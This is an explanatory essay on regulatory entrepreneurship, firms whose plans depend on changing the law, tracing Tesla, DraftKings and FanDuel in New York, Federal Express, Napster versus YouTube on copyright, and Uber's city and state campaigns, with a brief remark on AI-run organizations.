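# Regulatory entrepreneurship: firms that outgrow the law, and whether AI-run organizations could do it faster

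## What regulatory entrepreneurship is and when it works

Regulatory entrepreneurship means pursuing a line of business with a plan that depends in significant part on changing the law. The firm enters a market where its product is illegal, of doubtful legality, or unprofitable without new rules, and tries to change the law while it operates. Uber did this with taxi licensing and Airbnb with limits on short-term rentals. Some firms fail. Napster, the music-sharing service, lost in court over copyright and went bankrupt.

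The strategy relies on speed and political pressure. A firm can often gather users faster than a government can act, and those users may then complain to officials who need their votes. An organization run mostly by AI systems might launch and grow faster than a firm run by people, but it would still need people willing to take its side.

Two American law professors, Jordan Barry and Elizabeth Pollman, named the strategy. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, in its draft form (Barry and Pollman 2016), refers to "entering" a line of business that depends on legal change. The published version (Pollman and Barry 2017) replaces "entering" with "pursuing", which also covers a firm that discovers only after its launch that it needs the law to change.

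### How it differs from lobbying and from arbitrage

Companies have taken part in American politics since at least the 1800s, mostly to defend something they already had. Carmakers fought fuel-economy and emissions rules because those rules made cars more expensive to build, but their industry was already legal. Banks are a harder case because they kept pushing to loosen the laws that confined them to particular areas, and they grew as those limits weakened. Barry and Pollman still treat this as ordinary corporate politics, since the banks started with a legal, profitable business and wanted to expand it.

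Tesla best shows the contrast, because its plan depended on changing the law, while the large carmakers wanted a change but could do business without it. Many American states require carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and those laws had survived for more than fifty years despite several attempts by the large manufacturers to weaken them. Tesla's founders concluded that dealers would have poor incentives to sell electric cars, so they planned from the beginning to sell directly, even in states where that was illegal. By early 2016 Tesla had won exceptions in several states, though Ford's market value was more than twice Tesla's.

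Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form of a deal, but not its substance, to get better legal treatment while leaving the law as it is. A lender that writes up a loan as a sale and repurchase to escape a cap on interest is practising arbitrage. The lender doesn't want the cap debated, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur usually has to have that debate at some point and win it. The boundary is less clear in practice. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes regulatory entrepreneurship as including attempts to "exploit gray areas", a phrase that, taken alone, would also cover much arbitrage. The difference lies in the business plan, because a firm that plans to rely on a gap in the law indefinitely isn't trying to change the law.

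Barry and Pollman apply the label to a line of business rather than a whole company. When Google began work on self-driving cars, its search engine was plainly legal, but the cars could have no long-term commercial future until states allowed them on their roads. Google was therefore a regulatory entrepreneur in cars but not in search. A firm also does not need a new statute if a regulator credibly commits to not enforcing the existing law. The firm can then operate as if the legislature had repealed that law, though the commitment is worth somewhat less than a statute because a later official may take a different view.

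Barry and Pollman admit that regulatory entrepreneurship is a matter of degree, and they don't specify how important legal change must be to a firm's business for it to qualify. Outsiders can rarely read a firm's business plan, but they can sometimes find evidence in its securities filings. Tesla, for example, warned investors before its public offering that it would have to persuade regulators, as well as customers and suppliers, that its business model was sound.

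### The tactics

Most of these firms start selling before they ask for permission. Because the product is new, the firm can argue that legislators did not have it in mind when they voted, even if a statute forbids it on a literal reading. Barry and Pollman think the correctness of this argument is "not a first-order concern" for the firm, which only needs it to be plausible enough to keep the business open. Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit whom they quote at length, said that officers risk little beyond the company itself if the violation is minor and nobody gets hurt.

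The firm uses this time to grow. It becomes too big to ban when so many people use or depend on it that officials find a ban too politically damaging. This gives the firm a political reason to sell below cost, separate from ordinary marketing. Uber at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, and each new rider might object if a city took the service away.

How much a firm can grow depends on the response lag, the time between its launch and the first legal measure that stops or limits it. A company can decide to launch on its own, but a rule requires a series of decisions by people who disagree with each other. Wong set out the steps for Airbnb, each of which has to wait for the one before: established competitors notice and react, officials argue about whether existing law applies, someone proposes a rule, legislators debate, amend and pass it, and enforcement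 begins. Wong expected Airbnb to become a viable global business and win public acceptance before that process ended. This was an investor's opinion, not a measurement, but the reasoning seems sound. Much of the delay is deliberate, since hearings and appeals exist to keep governments from banning things by mistake.

When officials do act, the firm turns to its users for support. Uber's app, for example, connects riders directly to petitions (Pollman and Barry 2017). Regulatory entrepreneurs often do better by publicizing the dispute as widely as they can, whereas older companies mostly sought access to officials out of public view.

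They also use the quiet methods. Hyperloop Technologies was a startup that hoped to send passengers through vacuum tubes at over 700 miles an hour. While the technology was still largely an idea, the company added Jim Messina, President Obama's 2012 campaign manager, to its board. It needed rights of way across cities as much as engineering. Tesla spent more than half a million dollars a year on lobbyists in Texas, including former advisers to the governor. It had started far behind car dealers in political giving. In the 2011–2012 election cycle, Tesla gave $500 to state and local candidates across the country, while dealers and their employees gave more than $15 million.

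### The conditions for success

A firm must add users quickly so that it is large enough to have political influence before anyone stops it. Software companies can do this because one more user costs them almost nothing, while an advertising agency has to do separate work for each client. The firm must also be able to reach its users and persuade them to act. If people open its app every day, it has many chances to ask for help, and if it knows where they live, it can direct each complaint to the right legislator. People who earn money through the service have the strongest reason to respond.

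A firm's chances also depend on who its users are. Barry and Pollman cite research which found that American policy-making is strongly biased towards the status quo and that change is most likely when high earners want it, so affluent customers help. But affluent customers win little sympathy in television advertisements, and Barry and Pollman think, based on what they call anecdotal evidence, that a firm also needs people of modest means whose stories will. Uber had affluent riders and drivers of modest means.

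The firm has to be able to survive the penalty for breaking the law. If the only penalty is a fine on the company, it can treat the fine as a cost of entering the market, and if the fine is low enough, it may not need to change the law at all. Prison is different because investors cannot serve an executive's sentence. Running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some states, and Barry and Pollman report that this made mobile-payment companies noticeably more careful.

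State and local laws are easier to change than national ones. They usually change faster, which matters to a startup with limited cash, and the politics cost less. Two months before New York City's 2013 mayoral election, all the candidates together had raised about $35 million, while each side in the 2012 presidential race raised roughly $1 billion. A firm facing fifty states can also start with the friendliest, wait for a hostile governor to leave, and absorb some defeats, whereas it gets only one fight over a national law.

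Legislators and mayors are easier for a firm to pressure than judges, because they have to face voters. Federal judges hold office for life and have little reason to care about a petition. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet, lobbied Congress and the Federal Communications Commission before and after it lost in the Supreme Court in 2014, and still went bankrupt. Litigation can help even a firm that expects to lose, because a slow case gives it more time to grow.

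Startups are better placed to try this than established companies. A startup has no profitable business for an angry regulator to damage, and its investors will put up with years of losses and a real chance of total failure. An established firm has to worry about its existing customers and its reputation. Google could still take the risk, partly because its founders held a special class of shares that kept outside investors from overruling them.

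Barry and Pollman inferred these conditions from well-known cases, which seldom include firms that regulators closed in their first month. Their reasons for each condition are plausible, but the list can't be used to estimate a success rate. They do discuss some failures, including ResponsibleOhio, which spent over $20 million on a 2015 ballot initiative to legalize marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use in the state. The initiative lost despite having money, a state law to change and voters to decide the matter. Its backers were asking for a monopoly and had no existing customers to support them.

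### DraftKings and FanDuel in New York

The dispute over daily fantasy sports in New York is a fair test of the list because Barry and Pollman dated their draft 3 March 2016, before the outcome was known. In daily fantasy sports, a player pays an entry fee, picks a virtual team of real athletes within a salary cap, and scores points based on how those athletes perform that day or week. The operator pays prizes out of the fees and keeps a cut. Two startups, DraftKings and FanDuel, held nearly the whole market. Neither had shown a profit, but investors valued each at close to $1 billion, and both prioritized growth. They spent a combined $118 million on advertising in September 2015 alone, according to Fortune (2016).

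In October 2015 the fantasy sports companies operated in 45 states and stayed out of the other five, where the law looked unfriendly. One of the five was Washington, whose statutory definition of gambling is substantially the same as New York's. But the companies did operate in New York, which supplied about 10% of their revenue, according to Miller (2016), in *Tallying States' Activity on Fantasy Sports*. The wording of the statutes doesn't easily explain why they treated the two states differently.

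New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, began an investigation on 6 October 2015, at first into alleged misconduct by employees and unfair use of inside information. Five weeks later he challenged the business itself. In the New York Attorney General's *Notice to Cease and Desist and Notice of Proposed Litigation* (2015), sent to DraftKings on 10 November, his office argued that players were staking money on the performance of professional athletes, which they could not control, and that this was gambling under state law whatever the company called the stake. The office cited several criminal statutes but threatened only a civil suit for an injunction, restitution and penalties, so nobody at either company was facing prison.

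Both companies responded within hours by citing their customers, and DraftKings put the number in New York at over half a million. FanDuel had already collected more than 145,000 petition signatures in two weeks that autumn. On 13 November users rallied outside Schneiderman's office, and shortly afterwards both companies sued him (Roberts, 2015, *FanDuel, DraftKings file lawsuits against NY Attorney General*). Schneiderman told the Associated Press (2015) that the state's existing exceptions for racing and casinos did not mean companies could "create their own exemptions simply by defying the law".

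The companies lost the first substantive ruling, but the courts let them keep taking entries through the rest of the football season. On 11 December a judge granted Schneiderman a preliminary injunction, and another judge suspended it the same day (Roberts, 2015, *DraftKings, FanDuel Don’t Have to Leave New York—Yet*). In January appellate judges extended the suspension until the end of the appeal (Fortune, 2016).

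Meanwhile, the two companies were lobbying state legislatures. Consumerist's *Fantasy Sports Lobby Spending Millions To Push New Laws To Protect DraftKings* (2016), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they and their trade association were spending more than $10 million, with 78 lobbyists in 34 states. A year earlier the industry had employed four lobbyists. The companies offered states consumer protection rules and a share of the revenue in exchange for legal status.

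On 21 March 2016, FanDuel and DraftKings agreed to stop paid contests in New York. The terms reported in *FanDuel, DraftKings shut down daily fantasy sports games in New York* (Erman and Freifeld, 2016) were generous to the companies, though Schneiderman called the agreement a decisive victory for the rule of law. The companies would pay no penalty on the gambling claims even if a court later found the games illegal, and Schneiderman would drop those claims if the legislature legalized the games that year. The agreement was the first measure that stopped the contests. It came more than four months after the cease-and-desist letter, and well over a year after DraftKings had built a substantial business in New York, its second-largest market by revenue in 2014.

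In June the legislature passed a bill to legalize the games, with a Senate vote of 45 to 17 (Fortune, 2016), and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it on 3 August. Operators now had to register with the state's gaming commission and follow its rules, and the governor's office expected about $4 million in revenue for schools (*Governor Cuomo Signs Legislation to Legalize and Regulate Fantasy Sports in NYS*, 2016). New York was the eighth state to legalize the games and the seventh that year, according to the National Law Review's *New York Legalizes Daily Fantasy Sports* (2016). The law also let operators that had run contests in the state before November 2015 apply for temporary permits to carry on, which a competitor that had waited for clear legal permission before entering New York could not do. The eventual shutdown had fallen between football seasons.

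In October 2016 each company did agree to pay $6 million to settle false advertising claims, TicketNews reported from Schneiderman's announcement. The $12 million total was about a tenth of what the two had spent on advertising in a single month the year before.

Most of the conditions favoured the companies: a product that was easy to scale, users within easy reach, state law, civil penalties, an elected legislature and patient investors. But Barry and Pollman doubted that the companies could win much sympathy by pointing to their customers, since casual players might not care and a small group of experts took most of the winnings. Schneiderman's office had made a similar point about the winnings in its letter. The companies won anyway. Perhaps a sympathetic public face matters less than Barry and Pollman supposed, or perhaps lobbying money can substitute for one. In *New York Legalizes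 Fantasy Sports*, Rose (2016), a specialist in gambling law, attributed the bill to "massive lobbying". The petitions and the lobbying took place in the same months, so one cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

It does show that judges may defer to a legislature's view that a business is legal, which the list leaves out. Opponents of gambling sued to overturn the new law and won in a trial court in 2018 and on appeal in 2020. Both courts held that the contests were gambling, which the state constitution forbids. New York's highest court reversed them on 22 March 2022, by four votes to three according to ZwillGen's *NY Court of Appeals Upholds Legality of Interactive Fantasy Sports* (2022). Writing for the majority in *Jennifer White v. Andrew Cuomo*, DiFiore read the constitutional ban as not covering contests in which skilled players have substantial influence over the result.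 The majority deferred to the legislature on whether fantasy sports fit that description. Challengers had to prove the statute unconstitutional beyond a reasonable doubt, and the legislature's view would stand where the facts were fairly debatable. The dissenters thought the matter was not debatable, writing that "Everyone knows that sports betting is gambling" (quoted in the New York Appellate Digest, 2022).

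In 2015 the companies needed a judge to agree with their reading of the law. Once they had a statute, they needed only a reading that a legislature could reasonably hold, and they still won by only one vote. A firm that wins in the legislature therefore has a much easier case to argue when it goes back to court.

### Federal Express and the rarity of national success

Regulatory entrepreneurship doesn't require an app. Federal Express began in 1971, when federal law restricted air cargo, and at first it tried to work within the existing rules. When that failed, the company decided it could not be viable unless the law changed. It began lobbying hard for deregulation in 1976, and Congress passed it in 1977, which is very quick for Congress. Barry and Pollman call this a border case because the founders did not set out to change the law. But it fits the published definition better than that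 label suggests, since by 1976 the company was certainly pursuing a business that depended on legal change.

The speed owed a lot to luck. Federal Express's largest competitor, Flying Tiger Line, dropped its support for the existing system. The reversal mattered especially because the chair of the House aviation subcommittee, which had blocked Federal Express's earlier attempts, represented the district where Flying Tiger had its headquarters. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the agency that regulated Federal Express, was also an ally. If Flying Tiger had not changed its position, Federal Express would have had no other legislature to turn to, whereas DraftKings and FanDuel could lose in Nevada and keep operating in New York.

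## Napster and YouTube: two bets on copyright law

Copyright in the United States is federal law, like the air cargo rules that Federal Express had to change. Copyright disputes usually go to judges, who are harder for a company to sway by mobilizing its users than legislators are. Napster and YouTube both relied on other people's songs and videos to grow, before any court had ruled on services like theirs. Record companies forced Napster to stop within about two years, while YouTube won twice in the trial court and is still running.

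Both companies had one encouraging precedent, *Sony v. Universal*, in which film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984 by five votes to four. It held that a company isn't liable merely for selling a machine that some buyers use to infringe copyright, if the machine is capable of substantial lawful uses. It also counted taping a programme to watch later as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The case could easily have gone the other way. Barry and Pollman cite research showing that most of the justices still leaned towards the studios after oral argument. Millions of homes had video recorders by the time of the ruling, though it's hard to know whether that affected anyone's vote.

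It was unclear how far the Sony decision would protect an internet service, because Sony had no further dealings with buyers after selling them a video recorder, while an internet service deals with its users every day.

### Napster

In 1999, a college student named Shawn Fanning created and launched Napster, which let people copy music from each other's computers. Its free software sent the names of the songs on each user's hard drive to Napster's servers, which combined them into a central index of everything available from people online at that moment. When someone searched for a song and picked a file, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that held it. The song then passed directly from one computer to the other, so Napster never held a copy.

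Napster had about 200,000 users when record companies sued it in December 1999 and over 20 million by the court hearing the following July, according to A&M Records' *Brief of Plaintiffs / Appellees*. That is one side's account, but Napster itself forecast 75 million users by the end of 2000. According to Judge Marilyn Hall Patel's opinion in the Northern District of California's *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2000), Napster charged nothing, had no revenue, and planned to build a large user base before making money from it. An internal document advised "wooing the industry before we try to undermine it". An expert for the record companies sampled 1,150 downloads and found that copyright holders owned or administered at least 87% of them. Even with the lawsuit well under way, the venture capital firm Hummer Winblad paid $13 million for a fifth of the company in May 2000.

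In July 2000, Patel ordered Napster to stop helping its users copy the plaintiffs' music, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), decided the following February, the court agreed that the record companies would probably win on both contributory and vicarious infringement, the two theories under which one party is liable for another's infringement. A company commits contributory infringement if it knows about the infringement and materially contributes to it. Napster's index plainly contributed, and the industry had notified the company of more than 12,000 infringing files, some of which were still available. Vicarious infringement applies, even without knowledge, when a company has the right and ability to supervise the infringers and a direct financial interest in what they do. Napster could search its own index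 and expel any user, and free popular music attracted the users it hoped to profit from.

*Sony* helped Napster less than the company had hoped. The appeals judges thought Patel had focused too much on how people currently used the service and too little on the lawful uses it was capable of. But they held that *Sony* doesn't protect a company that knows of specific infringing files and leaves them available, and that it is no defence to vicarious infringement.

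They also narrowed the injunction, requiring the record companies to tell Napster which works to block and give it file names. Napster couldn't satisfy even the narrower order. In March 2001 it complained that the companies had sent it hundreds of thousands of titles in two days without any file names. Its filter matched text, so a song got through if a user had misspelled the title. Napster then switched off file transfers while it installed a filter that recognized the sound itself, and Patel ordered it to keep them off until it had made every effort to get infringement of the listed works "down to zero". The appeals court upheld that order in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (Beezer, 2002). Napster settled for about $26 million and went bankrupt, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*.

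Napster's tens of millions of users did not save it, partly because judges don't face voters. The users were also the ones infringing copyright, so each new user strengthened the record companies' case. The court treated the growing user base as evidence of financial benefit, and a survey indicating that college students were buying fewer CDs as evidence of harm. Napster was also badly placed to turn its users into a lobby. One of its founders had written that the company needed to remain ignorant of users' real names because they were exchanging pirated music. Not knowing who they were would have made it hard to direct their complaints to the right legislators.

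Congress could still have changed the law, and FWRV's *Summary of the Ninth Circuit’s Decision*, a law firm's note from 2001, mentions Senator Orrin Hatch's prediction that it might, but Congress did not act in time to help Napster. Napster had asked the court for something similar, a compulsory royalty that would let it pay for the music and keep operating, but the judges refused because this would give it an "easy out". Napster's users had little to lose if it shut down, because they could move to Kazaa or Grokster, which also let people swap music for free.

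### The safe harbor and YouTube

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 included a safe harbor, a provision that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. Section 512(c) of the copyright statute covers companies that store material for their users. To qualify, the company must name an agent to receive complaints and adopt a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. A copyright owner who finds an unauthorized copy sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the work and the copy's location. The company must then remove the copy promptly.

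The company must also remove a copy that nobody has reported if it knows that the particular item infringes, or is aware of facts that would make this obvious to a reasonable person ("red flag" knowledge). It loses its protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. But it has no general duty to search for infringing copies, and in practice the copyright owner does most of the searching. A company that meets the conditions pays no damages for unreported copies that it doesn't know about.

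Three former PayPal employees founded YouTube in February 2005. The Second Circuit's decision in *Viacom Int'l, Inc., Football Ass'n Premier League Ltd. v. YouTube, Inc* (2012) includes some of their e-mails, which the plaintiffs had obtained. In August 2005 one founder, Chad Hurley, wanted to take down a CNN clip of the space shuttle. Another, Steve Chen, predicted that if they left it up, somebody at CNN would notice and tell the legal department, and two weeks later YouTube would get a letter and remove the clip. The third, Jawed Karim, agreed to keep it, writing that "we can remove it once we're bigger and better known".

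Google bought YouTube in November 2006 for $1.65 billion in stock. Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued in March 2007, and England's Premier League and other rights holders followed in May. The two suits covered about 79,000 clips, and the plaintiffs wanted more than $1 billion, according to CDAS's *YouTube Stays Safe under DMCA “Safe Harbor”*. Viacom cited surveys in which YouTube's employees estimated that 75–80% of streams contained copyrighted material. The Premier League's side cited an estimate by Credit Suisse, Google's adviser, that over 60% of the content was "premium" copyrighted material and that owners had authorized only a tenth of that, which would mean more than half of YouTube's content was there without permission.

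Judge Louis Stanton ruled for YouTube in June 2010. He accepted that a jury could find that the company had welcomed infringing material, but held that it would lose the safe harbor only if it knew of specific infringing items. In April 2012 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that the knowledge must be specific but sent the case back. It held that he was wrong to require the same specific knowledge under the separate rule about profit and control. It also held that a jury might conclude from the founders' e-mails, which referred to particular clips, that the founders knew those clips infringed. The judges added that a company can't keep the safe harbor by deliberately avoiding such knowledge. But nobody had established whether the clips in the e-mails were among the 79,000 in the lawsuit.

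That proved decisive because Viacom conceded that neither side had the evidence to show, clip by clip, what YouTube had known. Goldman's *Viacom Loses Again* called this admission "devastating". Viacom argued that YouTube had to prove its own ignorance. According to Venable's *IP Buzz* (2013), Stanton called the argument "ingenious" but based on an "anachronistic" idea of the law. He ruled for YouTube again in April 2013. He also found that YouTube did not have the kind of control over infringement that would disqualify it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Viacom International v. Google Inc* (2013). Viacom appealed again, and the companies settled in March 2014 without disclosing the terms.

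By then YouTube had a different arrangement with many copyright owners. In October 2007 it began testing the system it now calls Content ID. An owner supplies a reference copy, and software compares new uploads with it. When there is a match, the owner can block the upload or leave it up and either track it or collect a share of the advertising money.

### Why one survived

The safe harbor does not clearly separate the two companies, although it is the obvious explanation for their different outcomes. Section 512(c) covers storing material for users, as YouTube did with videos, whereas Napster's music stayed on users' own computers. But another part of section 512 covers indexes and search tools, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether Napster could use it. The judges had doubts, including about whether Napster had adopted a proper compliance policy in time.

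When YouTube received a complaint, it could delete that copy of the video, and all the clips in the lawsuit had come down before Stanton's first ruling. When Napster expelled the people offering the 12,000 files, the songs remained available from other users. Napster's power to block users still counted against it under the ordinary law of vicarious infringement, even though it had too little control to comply. The Second Circuit refused to apply that test to YouTube because section 512 requires a host to remove material to keep its protection, which presupposes the same sort of power.

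The cases of two other companies suggest that control over files explains little without the statute. Grokster gave away file-sharing software with no central index of its own, so it couldn't police its users as Napster could, and the lower courts ruled in its favour. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result, holding that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. It pointed to evidence that Grokster and a similar company had courted former Napster users. Aereo, a television streaming company, had extensive control. It kept thousands of tiny antennas in its own buildings, assigned one to each subscriber who was watching, and argued that the subscriber was doing the copying. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided that Aereo closely resembled a cable company and was itself performing the programmes to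 the public. Section 512(c) would have been little use to either company, because neither was storing videos that its users had chosen to upload.

A rich backer can't have been enough to win, because Napster and Aereo both had one. The media group Bertelsmann lent Napster $50 million while continuing to sue it, eWeek reported, and Aereo's backers included the media executive Barry Diller. But money does seem to have mattered once a company had a good legal defence. Google could pay YouTube's lawyers for seven years, while Veoh, a similar video site, went bankrupt in 2010, a year before it won on appeal under the same safe harbor. Veoh's founder blamed the legal fight as well as the economy.

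Sharing revenue probably helped YouTube later, since copyright owners who collect advertising money have less reason to sue. But it didn't win YouTube the case, as Viacom continued its lawsuit for more than six years after Content ID appeared and the courts' reasoning didn't depend on payments. One group of plaintiffs complained that YouTube offered its identification tools only to chosen partners, and the Second Circuit held that YouTube was entitled to do so.

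The effect of timing is harder to judge. YouTube had two years before Viacom sued, while Napster had about six months, but Napster still reached 20 million users before its first injunction hearing. Aereo also had two years of mostly favourable rulings before it lost. The delay helped YouTube because no court ordered it to shut down in the meantime. By March 2010 people were watching over a billion videos a day on the site, which gave it a strong negotiating position. If Viacom had won an early injunction like the one against Napster, Google's money and the extra years would have helped much less.

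Later rulings have favored services like these. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), the Second Circuit held that a video site doesn't acquire red flag knowledge just because an employee watched a video containing nearly all of a recognizable song. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its customers' piracy. According to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, contributory infringement now requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the company encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it.

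The knowledge and assistance that counted against Napster in 2001 would therefore no longer be enough for contributory infringement. Napster might well lose anyway. Its internal documents would help a plaintiff prove intent, and it could still face a claim of vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not review in the Cox case, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes. The ruling may also weaken the bargain that protected YouTube, because a company that faces less risk for ignoring infringement has less reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* attributes this worry to the justices who wrote separately.

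## Uber in American cities and statehouses

Cities write most American taxi rules, so Uber mainly had to deal with mayors, councils and local regulators rather than the federal judges who decided the Napster and YouTube cases. Uber launched its phone app in San Francisco in 2010. The app matches riders with nearby drivers, sets the fare and takes a percentage. To passengers this looks much like a taxi service, which needed permission to operate in most cities.

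### Taxi law and Uber's way around it

Many cities required every cab to have a special licence, sometimes called a medallion, and issued very few of them. They often set fares by a fixed formula, and some chose the colour of the car. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017) lists other common requirements, including commercial insurance, special equipment and fingerprint checks on drivers.

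Cities had these rules because street hailing had a history of too many drivers and of overcharging, and because a passenger at the kerb can't easily compare prices. That last reason applies less to someone ordering a car by phone, and Uber worked more like a telephone dispatcher than a cab cruising for passengers.

Uber and its smaller rival Lyft said that they were not taxi companies, or even transport companies, because they only ran the software that connected drivers with riders. This was a poor description of a business that set the fares and could drop drivers from the app. But it let the companies argue that they needed no taxi licence and that their drivers were independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report from two groups that campaign for low-paid workers, cites experts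 who estimated that treating drivers as employees would add 30% to the companies' operating costs.

### Pressure on officials

Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand in San Francisco and did much the same elsewhere. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop in 2014, Uber sent its customers there the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds e-mailed him, and he spent the weekend replying. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. Several weeks later, the state granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

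The Illinois legislature passed a bill that would have restricted Uber, and the company used its app to ask riders to petition the governor for a veto. Barry and Pollman report that 25,000 people signed in the first hour. The governor vetoed the bill, and Uber then relied on ordinary lobbying to stop legislators from overriding him.

The best-known campaign took place in New York in July 2015, after Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of services like Uber. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed riders a 25-minute wait and directed them to a petition. The wait was Uber's prediction of the policy's effect, and the company had an interest in making the policy look bad. Uber also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall, which received more than 20,000 e-mails in five days. The city dropped the plan that month.

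Uber needed longer in Portland, Oregon, where a city ordinance obstructed its original plan for a service with professional drivers in black cars. A one-day promotion delivering free ice cream gave it a list of likely supporters, but only about 1,700 people signed the petition that followed. During 2014 Uber started service in the surrounding suburbs, including Vancouver, across the river in Washington State. Portland residents could then see the service operating a few miles away. In December Uber launched inside Portland without permission, and more than 7,000 people signed a new petition in four hours.

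Portland sued, and Uber suspended the service after about two weeks while officials wrote new rules. Uber tried to influence those rules. According to Borkholder and colleagues, it helped write the city's press release about the suspension and hired a political consultant who was also working on the mayor's re-election. In 2015 Uber and Lyft logged 453 meetings, calls and e-mails with the mayor, council members and their staff, 30% of all the lobbying the city recorded. The city let both companies back in that April, at first for a trial period.

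### Fines and Greyball

Fines did little to slow Uber. The company promised to pay its drivers' fines in several cities, so drivers had much less reason to stop. In Miami-Dade County, Uber and Lyft drivers collected nearly 5,000 citations in two years. Pennsylvania's utilities commission sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million in 2017, or less than $30 per violation.

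Some inspectors tried to catch drivers by ordering rides. Uber responded with a tool called Greyball, which used app data to identify officials and limit their ability to get a car. Portland's transportation bureau later found that Uber had tagged 16 officials' accounts during its unlicensed launch and denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. In May 2017 Reuters reported that Uber faced a criminal investigation over the software.

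Uber's use of Greyball is hard to reconcile with its argument that taxi law did not apply to it. If Uber had been confident in that argument, it could have let inspectors write tickets and then contested them in court. Instead, it hid from the inspectors, which lengthened the response lag. In Philadelphia, Uber blocked requests from people and internet addresses connected with the local taxi regulator. Ten months later, it had more than 12,000 drivers there and was still operating illegally.

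### From city rules to state law

California gave the companies their first general legal status. Lyft, Uber and Sidecar began offering rides in private cars in San Francisco in 2012. *How cities use regulation for innovation* (Flores and Rayle, 2016) describes the serious doubts that followed about whether the services were legal. In September 2013 the California Public Utilities Commission created a new category, the "transportation network company". These companies needed a state permit but not taxi medallions. They had to check their drivers' criminal records and the condition of their cars, and carry $1 million of insurance for each accident.

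The California Public Utilities Commission regulated limousines across the state, while cities regulated taxis. By putting Uber in a separate category, the commission took the main decisions about regulating it away from San Francisco and Los Angeles. The governor appoints the commission's members, so this early victory partly conflicts with the idea that regulatory entrepreneurs do best with elected officials.

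Colorado became the first state to create such a category by statute, in June 2014. In March 2015, a deal with the large car insurers removed one powerful opponent. By January 2018, 48 states and the District of Columbia had passed some law on ride-hailing, according to Borkholder and colleagues, though a few of these laws covered only insurance.

Many of the statutes also included state preemption, which stops cities from making their own rules on a subject. National League of Cities' *State Preemption of Local Authority Continues to Rise* (2018) counted 41 states that preempted city rules on ride-hailing, four more than a year earlier. Borkholder and colleagues also counted 41, including states that had removed only some local powers. Ballotpedia's *Local government responses to the sharing economy (ridesharing/homesharing)* (2017) counted 47, probably because it used a broader definition.

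The companies said they needed statewide laws because different rules in each city would make it hard to expand or to drive passengers from one city to another. The argument has some merit, since a driver in San Antonio may want to pick up a passenger in Austin. But the Texas A&M Transportation Institute found no clear evidence that local rules had significantly slowed the industry's growth. Borkholder and colleagues add that a company able to change its prices every few minutes could presumably keep track of city ordinances.

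They suggest two other motives. City officials knew the taxi business and regularly heard from taxi drivers, cab companies and disabled passengers, while state legislators were less familiar with it and easier to persuade. State law also helps determine whether a worker is an employee, which a city usually can't change. In 2015 Alaska's labor department told Uber that it could not operate there without paying into workers' compensation. In 2017 the legislature passed a law declaring that the drivers were not employees. By January 2018, 25 states had laws that presumed or declared the same thing.

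Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. E-mails show that the company wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of bills in Ohio and Oregon. In Florida, the sponsoring senator's staff sent Uber a draft that they called "our Uber language". These cases may not be typical, because Borkholder and colleagues wanted cities to keep their powers and chose states where the industry had been especially active. The e-mails are still strong evidence of how these bills came about.

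### Austin

Austin is the clearest case of a state overruling a city that resisted Uber. UberX, Uber's cheaper service with private cars, and Lyft started operating there illegally in the first half of 2014. That autumn, the council passed temporary rules to let them operate while it worked on permanent ones. It then decided to regulate them much like taxis, with fingerprint checks for drivers and a limit of 12 hours' driving in any 24. The companies especially disliked the fingerprinting because they relied on many casual drivers, who might not sign up if it took an extra trip and a wait.

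Uber aimed its campaign against fingerprint checks for drivers at Ann Kitchen, who chaired the Austin city council's mobility committee. Its app showed riders a "Kitchen" option offering a horse and buggy. The council required the checks anyway, and a petition backed by Uber and Lyft then forced a public vote on a replacement ordinance without that requirement. The companies spent $8.6 million on the ballot campaign, about $200 for every vote they received, and lost on 7 May 2016 by about 56% to 44%.

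Uber and Lyft stopped service in Austin two days after the vote. They had threatened to do the same elsewhere, and the move was meant to make voters and officials regret their decision. Smaller companies, including a local non-profit called RideAustin, moved in and accepted the fingerprint rule. That weakens the claim that the rule made the business impossible, although those companies did not have to recruit drivers on Uber's scale.

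The day after the vote, a Republican state senator announced that he would introduce a statewide bill. Texas cities have only the powers the state gives them, so the legislature could cancel Austin's ordinance and those of about twenty other cities. Austin's mayor testified against the bill, as did officials or representatives from Dallas, Houston, El Paso and San Antonio. It passed in May 2017 as House Bill 100. The law required a state permit and a background check without fingerprints, and dropped the limit on driving hours. The governor signed it on 29 May, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin that day, just over a year after leaving.

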